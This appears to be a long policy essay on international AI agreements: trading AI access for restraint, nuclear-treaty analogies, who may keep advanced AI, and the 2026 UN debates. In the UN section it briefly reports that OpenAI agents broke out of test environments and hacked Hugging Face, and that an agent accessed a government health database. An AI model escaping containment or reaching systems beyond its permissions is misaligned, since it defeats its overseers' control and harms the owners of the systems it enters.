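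Open weights let a state adapt a model to local languages, laws and crops, and keep patients' records inside the country. The developer can't take back a model it has released, though it can withhold the next version. It also can't enforce any conditions, because anyone with the weights can train away the model's safeguards. Open weights are therefore suitable payment only when the model would be safe for anyone to have.

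One way to meet that condition is to share older models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical crisis in which China threatens war unless the United States slows down. Under the resulting agreement, China mainly inspects American data centres, and it might also receive the previous generation of American models or a direct share of the economic gains. Older models help a rival less, and their developers have had longer to discover what they can do. But age is a poor measure of danger when models improve quickly, because last year's model may still be able to help someone make a pathogen.

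**Chips.** A hospital network that owns its chips does not depend on a foreign company's servers, but chips that run models can also train them. At the speed assumed in the draft superintelligence agreement, 1,000 donated H100s could reach the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days. The recipient would need on-site inspectors or hardware that blocks large training runs.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the whole approach could fail if ordinary economies come to depend on the same chips that advanced AI needs, because a regime that restricts access to those chips would then be difficult or impossible to build.

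**Training capacity** includes engineers who know how to train large models and a data centre to train them in. A government that wants to shape AI as well as use it would value this most, but it is also almost exactly what the agreement asks the state to give up. Similarly, an enrichment plant gives its owner most of what it needs for a bomb.

A shared project might reduce the problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an American-led partnership in which states jointly buy a large cluster and train a model on it. Members could then use the model through a central interface or receive the weights. Receiving the weights would be faster and more efficient for members, but the project is meant to withstand espionage by states, and its security would then depend on its most careless member.

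The premise holds better the less control the recipient has, so it holds best for interface access and worst for training capacity. This is because a supplier can prevent misuse only if it can refuse service, and a supplier that can refuse service to a terrorist can also refuse it to a government because of how that government votes at the United Nations.

### When sharing technology can buy restraint

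In *The IAEA Solution*, the political scientists Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model such a trade between two rivals competing over a technology whose rewards go mostly to the winner and whose risks fall on everyone. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares discoveries of other kinds in return. Because no court enforces the pact, it lasts only if each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it.

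This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than their model. A laggard has a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and racing costs 4, so racing is worth 0.1 × 100 − 4 = 6. The laggard would therefore agree to restraint in return for access worth 7, but not for access worth 5.

The leader may be glad to offer the laggard a package in return for leaving the race. If there are only two contestants and one of them must win, the laggard's exit raises the leader's chance of winning from 90 to 100 per cent, a gain of 10. Both are better off if the package is worth more than 6 to the laggard and the leader gives up less than 10 to provide it. Fear of a catastrophe further reduces what the laggard would accept. If its own entry added two percentage points to the risk of a disaster in which it would lose 100, racing would be worth only 4 to it.

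If the leader offered cash worth 7 instead of technology, it could stop paying once the laggard had let its own programme decay. Stafford and Trager find that a technology-sharing bargain can work even when the leader cannot credibly promise to pay, because the laggard can still threaten to resume the race. States without nuclear weapons gave up a comparable threat when they extended the NPT indefinitely in 1995.

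However, the shared technology must not improve the laggard's chance of winning too much. If it raised that chance from 10 to 15 per cent, racing would be worth 11, and access worth 7 would no longer be enough. Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing can narrow the gap and draw a country into a race it would otherwise have avoided. So the bargain also depends on the access claim's second premise, because it requires technology that is useful in hospitals and factories but does little to help its recipient win the race.

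Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The invented numbers illustrate one possible reason. A laggard with a 1 per cent chance of winning would lose money by racing, so the leader doesn't need to offer it anything to stay out. A laggard with a 45 per cent chance would want more than 41 to stay out, and the leader may have nothing that is both worth that much and safe to share.

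#### Why monitoring need not be perfect

Stafford and Trager also show that their bargains do not require either side to monitor the other perfectly. To extend the illustration, suppose the laggard accepts access worth 7 and then races in secret. Because it has to hide, its chance of winning is only 5 per cent, at the same cost of 4, so the secret programme adds 1 to the value of its access. If inspectors catch it at the outset, it loses the access and falls back on the open race, worth 6.

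| Access offered | If honest | If it cheats and escapes | If caught at the outset | Detection rate that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 50% |
| Worth 9 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 25% |

With the smaller offer of access, inspectors have to catch half of all secret programmes to make cheating unattractive, but with the larger offer a quarter is enough, because the laggard has more to lose. Generous access can therefore make up for some weakness in inspection. The laggard also needs to check on the leader, which may be easier because a government will notice if the promised models stop arriving.

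This reasoning fails if inspectors find a secret project only after it has succeeded, because the country then no longer minds losing its access. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that the time available to find such a project may shrink during a pause. Computing power keeps growing even when everyone complies, so a secret project could reach the frozen frontier faster each year. Incentives also do not stop a government that miscalculates. If one project could cause a global catastrophe, a 50 per cent detection rate is frightening even if it would deter any rational government.

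More basically, the pact is limited as a safety measure because it stops only the laggard's project. The laggard's exit may let the leader proceed more carefully, but the leader's project continues.

### Why the poorest states would get the least

Suppose a state gains 100 by winning the AI race and spends 4 to enter it. A state with a 30 per cent chance of winning would want more than 26 in exchange for its restraint. A state with no chance would lose 4 by racing, so it will stay out without being offered anything, and by this logic the leading states owe it nothing. The bargain rewards countries according to the threat they pose, so it favours those that could nearly build frontier AI themselves, most of which are already fairly rich.

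In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors for North Korea in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme, along with 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The reactors were never finished, but no poor country that had kept its promises under the NPT received a similar offer. Payment for restraint can even encourage countries to start dangerous programmes so that others will pay them to stop.

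Stafford and Trager explain what a leader might have to give in return for restraint, which may differ from what anyone deserves. But the access claim has the same bias, because its first premise measures what a state is owed by the value of the option it gives up, and an option that the state could never have used is worth very little.

Poorer countries can accept this logic and still have two good replies. One is that their chances may improve as training gets cheaper. If costs fell by two-thirds each year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $400,000 in five years.

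The other reply is that a country can help or harm the agreement without training a model. It could host developers who want to escape the rules, or let smuggled servers pass through its ports. Malaysia's cooperation on chip smuggling is valuable to Washington whether or not Malaysia could build frontier AI, and Malaysia could reasonably ask for something in return.

Neither reply offers much help to a country with unreliable electricity, no data centres and no part in the chip trade. Such a country has almost nothing to renounce, so its claim to AI access has to rest on need or on other countries' responsibility for the danger.

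### Three ways to write the bargain

Three proposals try to build this payment into an agreement. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Emery-Xu and his co-authors describe an "NPT+", in which a few powers keep advanced AI and compensate the rest. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), from the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, proposes a binding agreement that covers only extreme risks.

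NPT+ and O'Keefe's proposal differ most in who has to accept limits. NPT+ puts the heaviest limits on countries outside the club, while members follow looser norms about how they use the technology. Under O'Keefe's proposal, every member, including the United States, would regulate frontier AI within its own borders, and members would cooperate to keep high-risk systems away from non-members.

Stauffacher's limits would reach the fewest developers. They would apply only to systems trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also show abilities well beyond those of earlier systems. Governments would decide for themselves how to treat all other systems. The model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators agreed on common rules for the banks whose failure could bring down the whole financial system and left other banks to national supervisors.

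The threshold also affects how much hardware a country can safely receive. Stauffacher's threshold is 100 to 1,000 times higher than the ban in the draft superintelligence agreement. The 1,000 H100s that could exceed the draft's limit in twelve days would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. With a high threshold, poorer countries give up little and rich ones can share hardware generously. But better methods could let someone build a catastrophic system below the threshold, so Stauffacher wants a UN scientific panel to review it regularly.

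O'Keefe offers the longest list of possible benefits: subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them, computing capacity reserved for a country's own use, training for its people, and cash. Recipients would choose from the list and help draft the whole agreement from the beginning. O'Keefe also recognises that a country might collect its chips and model weights and then leave. The benefits therefore have to be valuable to members but of little use for breaking the rules after leaving, and O'Keefe does not claim to know how to design them.

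Emery-Xu and colleagues rely more on interfaces, which avoids that problem but leaves recipients dependent. They concede that NPT+ probably cannot avoid dividing the world into ranks. They add that poorer states may want security guarantees as well as economic transfers. That fits the nuclear record, in which protection seems to have done more than access to technology to keep capable states from building weapons.

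Stauffacher puts more weight on things that countries can keep. International funds would treat open models as public goods, and would pay to adapt them and to build regional computing centres. One example is Apertus, a model from two Swiss universities, which published its weights, data and training methods. Chinese companies also release several of their leading models with open weights. This approach would probably bring most of the everyday benefits of AI to poorer countries, but it can't extend to the most capable systems, because nobody should publish a model that falls under the binding rules.

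Stauffacher is also the most direct about the NPT, whose promise of technology much of the Global South regards as under-delivered. A similar promise about AI would be credible only if access were "real, funded, and early". The last condition seems the most important, because a country that gives up its options before help arrives has to trust a promise from suppliers who already have what they wanted.

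Excluded countries would object to NPT+ if the compensation were poor, and companies inside the club would also put pressure on it because they would want to sell to those countries. Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect this pressure to grow as the danger appears to recede. They cite the strict Western controls on exports to the communist bloc, which gave way to a looser arrangement after the Cold War. A successful AI agreement might weaken in the same way, because years without a catastrophe would make the restrictions look unnecessary.

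### What the United States and China already offer

China and the United States already offer AI to other countries, but neither requires them to promise not to build frontier AI in return. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China named shared benefits as a principle and promised poorer countries infrastructure and AI products. In 2024 the United States announced a partnership with $100 million for AI skills and access in developing countries. Dennis and colleagues consider both offers partly strategic, because countries that receive help may side with the giver on how to govern AI.

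American policy has since moved towards exports. In its last days, the Biden government issued a rule that would have sorted countries into tiers and capped chip sales to most of them. The Trump government dropped the rule in May 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) favoured keeping some form of tiers in its replacement, with better terms for partners such as India and Poland, and using chips as leverage in deals with countries that lean towards neither the United States nor China. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote complete packages of American AI abroad, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The same month, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and offered to share Chinese experience and products with developing countries.

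These offers make it harder to trade access for restraint. A government has little reason to renounce anything for a model that it can buy from Washington or download from a Chinese company without conditions. O'Keefe foresaw that Chips for Peace might have to compete with less demanding offers from China. The main suppliers could address this by agreeing on common terms, as nuclear exporters did after India's test in 1974. Buyers would probably see that as another cartel, with some justification.

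American advisers are also fairly open about wanting to limit what recipients build. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, recommended support for AI applications abroad partly because they would reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. It favoured data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes the United States in computing power. Support for applications is a kind of restraint bargain in which the recipient gets useful software but may never be told that it is giving something up.

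### The objection that recipients rent and never own

Critics of benefit sharing worry that schools, banks and ministries in poorer countries would come to depend permanently on models that foreign companies run and can switch off. Dennis and colleagues compare the suppliers' power to that of countries that control oil or financial networks. Suppliers could also attach conditions, such as a ban on developing competing models or a requirement to use one company's servers. If a supplier withdrew its help after a country had planned around it, the country could end up worse off than if it had never accepted the help.

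Rented access can disappear quickly, as it did for Chinese developers when Washington closed overseas data centres to them in November 2026. War can also cut off access, even if no one intends it to. According to Stauffacher, strikes on data centres in the Gulf in 2026 disrupted banking, transport and logistics in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

Every country depends on imports, as a common reply points out, but a country can lose the use of imported AI faster than that of imported aircraft. Few countries make their own airliners or cancer drugs, and nobody thinks that a fair aviation treaty must give each state an aircraft factory. However, an airline that loses its supplier can keep flying for months on the planes and spare parts it has, while a ministry that loses its interface to an AI model has no service by the next morning.

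Competition between suppliers offers better protection. The United States and China each find it harder to bully a country that can turn to the other for AI. But a serious agreement would most likely be a pact between those two powers, which would give them a shared interest in controlling who gets advanced AI and could end the rivalry that now protects their customers.

A stronger reply is that recipients can own some forms of access. They can store open weights at home and run them on their own chips under inspection. For more dangerous models, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes tamper-resistant devices that control what a chip may compute. A leading state could place a model on another state's secured chips without being able to take it back or see how it is used, while the hardware enforced the agreed limits. Safety would then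 no longer depend on the leading state's power to cut off access. This requires hardware that a determined government cannot crack, and O'Keefe warned in 2024 that nobody yet knew how well such mechanisms would resist well-funded attackers.

The same paper suggests giving each bloc of states the ability to disable much of the others' AI hardware. Blocs would rarely use this veto, but weaker ones could threaten to use it if the leaders moved too fast or stopped sharing. The veto would answer the objection more fully than any gift could, because the leading states would also depend on the weaker ones. For that reason, it is hard to imagine the leading states accepting it unless they were so afraid that they would want a halt anyway.

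A more modest nuclear precedent is the reserve of reactor fuel that the IAEA has kept in Kazakhstan since 2019. Members can buy from it if their normal supply breaks down and they meet the IAEA's conditions. An AI equivalent might hold copies of approved models, and enough computing capacity to run them, at a site that no single supplier controls. It would not provide the newest systems, but it would keep hospitals that rely on AI running during a dispute.

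These arrangements can give a country secure use of AI, but not the ability to train a frontier model, which a restraint agreement would rule out. The objection is therefore sound if a bargain offers only interface access. If the bargain also includes these arrangements, the objection is to giving up frontier training at all, and a government that insists on owning the means to build frontier AI is rejecting the agreement rather than asking for better terms.

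## Who may keep advanced AI and who writes the rules

A government that demands the means to build frontier AI has a stronger case if other governments are keeping theirs. Free models, chips or money would not settle its complaint about this inequality, because the complaint is about the country's standing among others. One equity claim about standing is that the countries leading in AI must give up whatever they deny to everyone else. The other is that every country bound by the rules should have a say in writing them.

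### What disarmament would mean for AI

A nuclear-weapon state disarms by dismantling its warheads. There is no single equivalent step for AI, and the four most likely candidates differ in what the leader in AI would give up and how easily it could undo the step.

| Measure | What the leader loses | Can inspectors confirm it? | How fast can the leader reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting models | Abilities it already has | No | At once, from a hidden copy |
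| Halting training | Future improvements | Fairly well in large data centres | Within months |
| Capping chips | Part of its capacity to train and run models | Fairly well, except for hidden chips | As fast as it can make or buy more |
| International control | Sole command of the most advanced work | Yes, since outsiders run the site | As soon as it seizes the site |

Deleting models sounds most like disarmament but is the hardest to prove. When South Africa gave up its six bombs, inspectors could compare the uranium they found with years of production records. Copying a model leaves no comparable record. Deletion would also end the model's harmless uses. It makes most sense alongside limits on hardware, because a very large model is of little use without chips to run it.

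Halting training is closer to a nuclear test ban, because it stops improvement but leaves existing systems in place. India, which had called for an end to nuclear tests since 1954, blocked the test-ban treaty at negotiations in Geneva in 1996. It objected that the text had no timetable for disarmament and would let the nuclear-weapon states keep refining their arsenals with computer simulations. Two years later, India tested nuclear bombs. A country without frontier AI could make a similar complaint about a halt that lets the leaders keep using the models they have.

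A cap on chips most resembles the treaties that reduced American and Russian arsenals, because inspectors can count chips, but its level would be difficult to set. By Epoch AI's figures for where AI compute has gone, an equal cap at China's level would require the United States to give up roughly 86 per cent of its hardware, much of which runs models for ordinary customers. Negotiators could fix a ratio instead, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did when it allowed Britain, the United States and Japan battleships in the proportion 5:5:3. Britain and the United States scrapped ships under that treaty, but Japan came to resent its lower rank, demanded parity and left the treaty system in 1936.

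The record of Article VI of the NPT suggests that states with a powerful technology rarely give it up. AI may be different because a system that might escape its developer's control endangers its owner too, whereas a bomb deters attack and does nothing until its owner uses it. A government that believes in this danger therefore has a selfish reason to give the system up. But a government that expects to stay in control will see the system as a source of power and will probably keep it, as the nuclear-weapon states have kept their weapons.

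The leading countries could also keep arguing about whether they had disarmed. If AI's value rises by degrees, as Horowitz and Kahn think, no obvious line separates giving up advanced AI from giving up a little of it.

### A ban, a freeze and a licence

An agreement could avoid the problem of who may keep a technology by stopping it before anyone has it. Whether the agreement also avoids dividing states into two classes, as the NPT does, depends on where it sets the limit.

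| Agreement | Rule on paper | What the leaders keep | Does it create two classes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on systems that nobody has | The same for all | Their models, chips and experience | No, though some countries stay much closer to the line |
| Freeze at or below today's frontier | The same for all | Models already above the limit | In effect, based on what each country did before the freeze |
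| Licence for a few states | Different for licensed states | The right to build | Yes, openly |

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a precedent for banning something before anyone has it. It forbids every party to put nuclear weapons into orbit, and since no country had done so, none had to dismantle anything. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted it in the year it opened for signature. A ban on superintelligence could work the same way, but only until someone builds it. After that, governments would have to choose between making the builder give it up and making an exception. The NPT made exceptions for countries that had tested early enough, so China, which first tested in 1964, qualified as a nuclear-weapon state, but India, which first tested in 1974, did not.

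A freeze treats every future training run alike, but a country's position depends on what its companies trained before the deadline. The deadline resembles the NPT's cut-off date of 1 January 1967. The draft superintelligence agreement is such a freeze because its limit is below models that already exist, even though it aims at systems that nobody has. A freeze is still more equal than the NPT, because the AI leaders would also have to stop training models above the limit, while nuclear-weapon states may keep building and improving their bombs. The leaders' advantage might also shrink as other countries trained models up to the limit and the leaders' existing models aged.

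Only the licence fully reproduces the NPT's two classes of country. The "NPT+" proposal, with its small club of AI powers, is a scheme of this kind. The division could be softened by offering a licence to any country that met published safety standards, so that a country's status would depend on its present conduct rather than its past achievement. But the offer would mean little if only American and Chinese laboratories could meet the standards, and each extra licence would add another project that might go wrong. Granting many licences or none can therefore be fair, but granting none would be safer.

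### The Baruch Plan

*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the 1946 Baruch Plan as the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. The plan, which failed, would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body and left states only safer activities, under licence.

The plan's author, the financier Bernard Baruch, added two important conditions. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy the bombs and then discuss controls. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Soviet opposition then blocked the plan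 in the Security Council.

People who worry about AI tell the story of the Baruch Plan in two ways. In *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a leader with a few years' head start offers to put a dangerous technology under international authority, and a rival refuses because it fears losing its own chance. To the Soviet Union, the plan looked like a demand to stop its programme, open its territory and trust the Americans to disarm later. Even if the Americans did disarm, they would still know how to make a bomb, and Soviet scientists would not.

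Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, contrast this failure with the NPT, which they say became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that a broad treaty on AI will follow until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" means and why restraint would benefit them all.

A fairer agreement does not necessarily win more support. On paper, the Baruch Plan was more equal than the NPT, since it would eventually have left no country with nuclear weapons, while the NPT left five countries with them. The NPT succeeded because it favoured both the United States and the Soviet Union, the two states that could have wrecked it. An AI pact that locked in an American lead would probably fail because it would not favour China, but one that locked in a joint American and Chinese lead might succeed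 easily while disadvantaging everyone else.

The Baruch Plan is only one case, however. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb with the help of spies, and Stalin might have refused any terms. American motives were also mixed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951 in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. They warn in the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), that support for radical schemes of control "can be tenuous and cynical". The safest lesson is that an AI agreement has a better chance if both sides stop and admit inspectors at the same time, because a rival has to trust the leader throughout if the leader gives up its advantage last.

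### Whether to lengthen the American lead first

Some Americans draw the opposite lesson and want to negotiate from greater strength. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that a coalition of democracies should first gain a clear advantage in AI, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries. It could then offer AI's benefits to more and more countries, until its rivals preferred joining to competing.

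The bargaining argument is sound up to a point, because a weaker competitor asks for less in return for leaving a race. A large lead would also let the United States slow down without being overtaken.

But the US lead may already be long enough to allow slower research. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) considers "pacing", deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. The United States is only a few months ahead in research but has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and Parrack argues that this compute advantage makes pacing feasible. If China's compute doubled every nine months, as the power of newly sold chips does worldwide, it would need nearly two and a half years to reach America's present level. Rhodium Group expects strict controls to double the 2027 compute lead, which would add only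 another nine months on the same assumption.

Those months could damage trust considerably. Chinese experts quoted by Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, see both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. The article presents even Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down as a way to protect the American lead. It appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so it may reflect the government's line more than independent judgement. That distinction hardly matters to negotiators, because they have to convince the government.

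Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, but argues that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. Such a threat works only if China believes that the United States would stop once it had a deal. That is hard to believe when American officials describe staying ahead of China as the goal.

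Nuclear history also gives little support to waiting for a bigger lead before negotiating. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb from 1945 to 1949, a stronger position than it has in AI, and it did not get an agreement. It and the Soviet Union first capped their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had largely caught up. AI rivals might not survive a long wait for parity, but the nuclear record suggests that a bigger lead makes a country more confident without making its rival more willing to sign.

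Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think that neither the United States nor China is ready to slow down, but that the two still have plenty to discuss. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes starting with a shared way to define urgent safety concerns. Opening such talks seems a better use of the current U.S. lead than trying to extend it, because the United States can make the first offer without much risk while it is ahead.

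### Who drafts and who votes

Even if a pact satisfied both powers, nearly 200 other countries would have to follow rules they had not written. Such countries have very different roles in the nuclear and climate regimes.

The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the committee that negotiated the NPT. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) lists the committee's 18 members, which included Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. The smaller members had some influence, and Mexico, for example, proposed much of the language on sharing technology and on disarmament negotiations. But the superpowers decided which changes to accept, and most of the treaty's 191 parties had no seat on the committee. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

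Exclusion from the negotiations limited membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France never took its seat on the negotiating committee, and the communist government in Beijing was not yet in the UN. Both had nuclear weapons, and both stayed out of the treaty until 1992. Taking part does not guarantee consent either, since India joined the negotiations but never joined the treaty.

The IAEA shares power more widely. Its Board of Governors has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the most advanced country in any of eight world regions that the ten do not cover. In practice this fills 13 seats. The full membership elects the other 22, with a quota for each region. Decisions usually need a simple majority, and no country has a veto.

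Deciding which country is "most advanced" is also a political judgement. In 1977 the Board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had the continent's leading nuclear industry but practised apartheid. An AI board that followed this model would always include the United States and China, and would guarantee seats for Africa and Latin America. The draft superintelligence agreement, by contrast, begins with a council of two members.

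Almost every country can take part in climate negotiations. The parties have never agreed on a voting rule, because oil exporters objected to one in the 1990s, so they decide nearly everything by consensus. At Copenhagen in 2009, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the final terms of a deal among themselves. Several other countries, including Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela, refused to endorse it, and the conference only "took note" of the text. A year later, the parties adopted much of its content at Cancún, after a process that more of them considered fair.

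It would be natural to assume that a small group works faster, but the dates are less clear.

| Agreement | From first draft or mandate to agreed text | From agreed text to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 34 months | 21 months |
| UNFCCC | 15 months | 22 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | 32 months | 86 months |
| Paris Agreement | 48 months | 11 months |

For the UNFCCC, the first column starts when formal talks opened. The UNFCCC was the quickest to write, although nearly every country took part, because it required very little of them. Kyoto took longest to enter into force because it imposed binding targets on rich countries and then lost US support. An agreement's demands seem to affect its speed at least as much as the number of countries writing it.

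Speed matters more once an agreement is running, and on technical matters a board that votes is clearly better than one that needs consensus. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The NPT's 2026 review conference, which needed consensus, broke down over Iran's nuclear programme. An AI regime would have to revise its limits every few months, and under a consensus rule one objection could leave an obsolete limit in place.

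Wider participation is worth the delay when an agreement depends on willing cooperation or decides who gets what. Inspectors need help from customs officers and police in countries with small AI industries, and those countries' governments are more likely to provide it if they helped write the rules. Countries have the strongest claim to a say when the rules permit force, because a country that others may bomb for breaking an agreement has a serious complaint if nobody asked for its consent.

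Equal votes are also unfair, because they give Tuvalu as much weight as India. They would also let countries with no frontier developers set limits whose immediate burden falls on the countries that have them. Neither problem justifies denying most countries a say, but both suggest that votes can be fair without being equal. The IAEA's mixture of designated and elected seats is a reasonable model.

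### The UN debates of 2026

Demand for a say in the rules on AI rose quickly in 2026. At the UN General Assembly's general debate in September, 128 of 194 delegations raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). More delegations mentioned AI than climate change or human rights, according to 尚's report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕* (2026). The count measures attention rather than agreement, since a delegation could mention AI to ask for limits on it or for more of it.

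On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which called the meeting, argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to get. Recent events made that argument easier to make. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

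The company heads who spoke asked for cooperation. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring AI's abilities and risks. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would not divide countries into classes, because a 1972 convention already forbids biological weapons to all its parties. But it would not address who may build the most capable models.

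Developing countries wanted a part in setting the rules. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Council that they could not remain "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). She objected to receiving standards that her country had too small a role in creating. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, compared AI with climate change and said developing countries should have an equal voice on both.

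The Security Council cannot easily provide that voice. Its five permanent members, each with a veto, are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, while Congo's seat lasts two years. If the Council set the rules for AI, it would extend this hierarchy to AI as well.

The United States rejects global rules on AI altogether. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. He also dismissed concern about AI's risks as a "hoax". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This position reflects a reasonable worry that governments with no AI industry of their own would vote to restrain America's. But it leaves open how the United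 States would stop a dangerous project in a country it had refused to negotiate with.

China takes the opposite position. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said China would consult other countries through the UN on the future of AI governance, and named open-source cooperation and shared benefits among its principles, according to China Daily (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) likewise describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. China risks little by taking this position while American opposition prevents binding rules. The position also wins it support abroad, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Beijing is using open-source AI to try to win over the rest of the world. China's sincerity would be easier to judge if it accepted foreign inspectors in its own data centres.

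Despite their public differences, China and the United States agreed at a three-day summit in Washington that week to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House told CBS News that they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". By 2 October, Trump was again rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

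The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline limited no weapons, but the two governments finished the NPT five years later, so a modest start does not rule out a larger agreement. The immediate problem is that incidents also affect countries outside the channel, such as Australia, where an intruder got into the health statistics.

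The UN's own bodies include everyone but have little power. In November Guterres told the Security Council that most states had had little say in the AI that will shape their futures. He pointed to the new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives every country a voice, and to a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said that countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility, a principle similar to one in the climate regime. So far most countries have a say only in non-binding forums, and not in the arrangements made by the two leading powers.

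### How countries outside the frontier can influence the outcome

Countries can also gain influence by controlling something that AI developers need. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that countries of the global South can play more than a marginal part in preventing an AI catastrophe. They identify four sources of influence: computing facilities, workers who help train models, programmers who adapt open models, and a record of shaping international rules.

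Computing facilities now look like the strongest of these sources of bargaining power. A country with a large data centre can decide who may train AI there and whether inspectors may enter. Abungu and colleagues cited India as a country building its own supercomputers. At the time, it had completed 18 and had four on a list of the world's 500 fastest. Since then, developers have rented data centres in many more countries, and an agreement could fail in any of them. But a host has to use this power carefully, because a developer can take its next project elsewhere.

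Workers have less influence. Developers improve models by having people rate their answers, and much of this work goes to low-wage countries. One contractor to OpenAI paid workers in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments could raise minimum wages or taxes on the work, which would make advanced models more expensive to build. They concede that rich companies might simply pay. By a rough calculation, doubling a wage of $16 a day for 10,000 workers over 250 days would cost $40 million, enough to buy about 1,300 H100 chips at 2025 prices. A frontier training run uses at least 10,000. Higher wages would be good for the workers but would hardly slow developers, who can also replace some human ratings with ratings from AI.

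Programmers can adapt an open model anywhere, so every country's domestic law matters to some extent. In an early example, researchers made the chatbot Vicuna by further training an open model on 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. An AI judge rated its answers at 92 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. More targeted tests found that imitations of this kind copied the original's confident style better than its knowledge. Later methods narrowed the gap, which makes rules on what people may do with open models more important in countries that will never train a frontier model.

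Small countries have had more influence over international rules than the history of the NPT suggests. In the 1990s rich countries wrote strong patent protection into world trade law. African countries, Brazil and India then argued that public health should come before patents, and in 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization declared that governments could license cheaper copies of patented medicines. The countries that pushed for this had little economic power, but their argument was simple, they acted together, and they could refuse to agree to a new round of trade talks that rich countries wanted.

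Abungu and colleagues use this case to show how much depends on the narrative that developing countries adopt. The same influence can work against restraint, as it did when some governments argued that cutting carbon would hold back their growth. Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if developing countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. Some governments already want more countries to build AI. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models. Giving more countries a say in the rules could therefore lead to looser limits on frontier AI.

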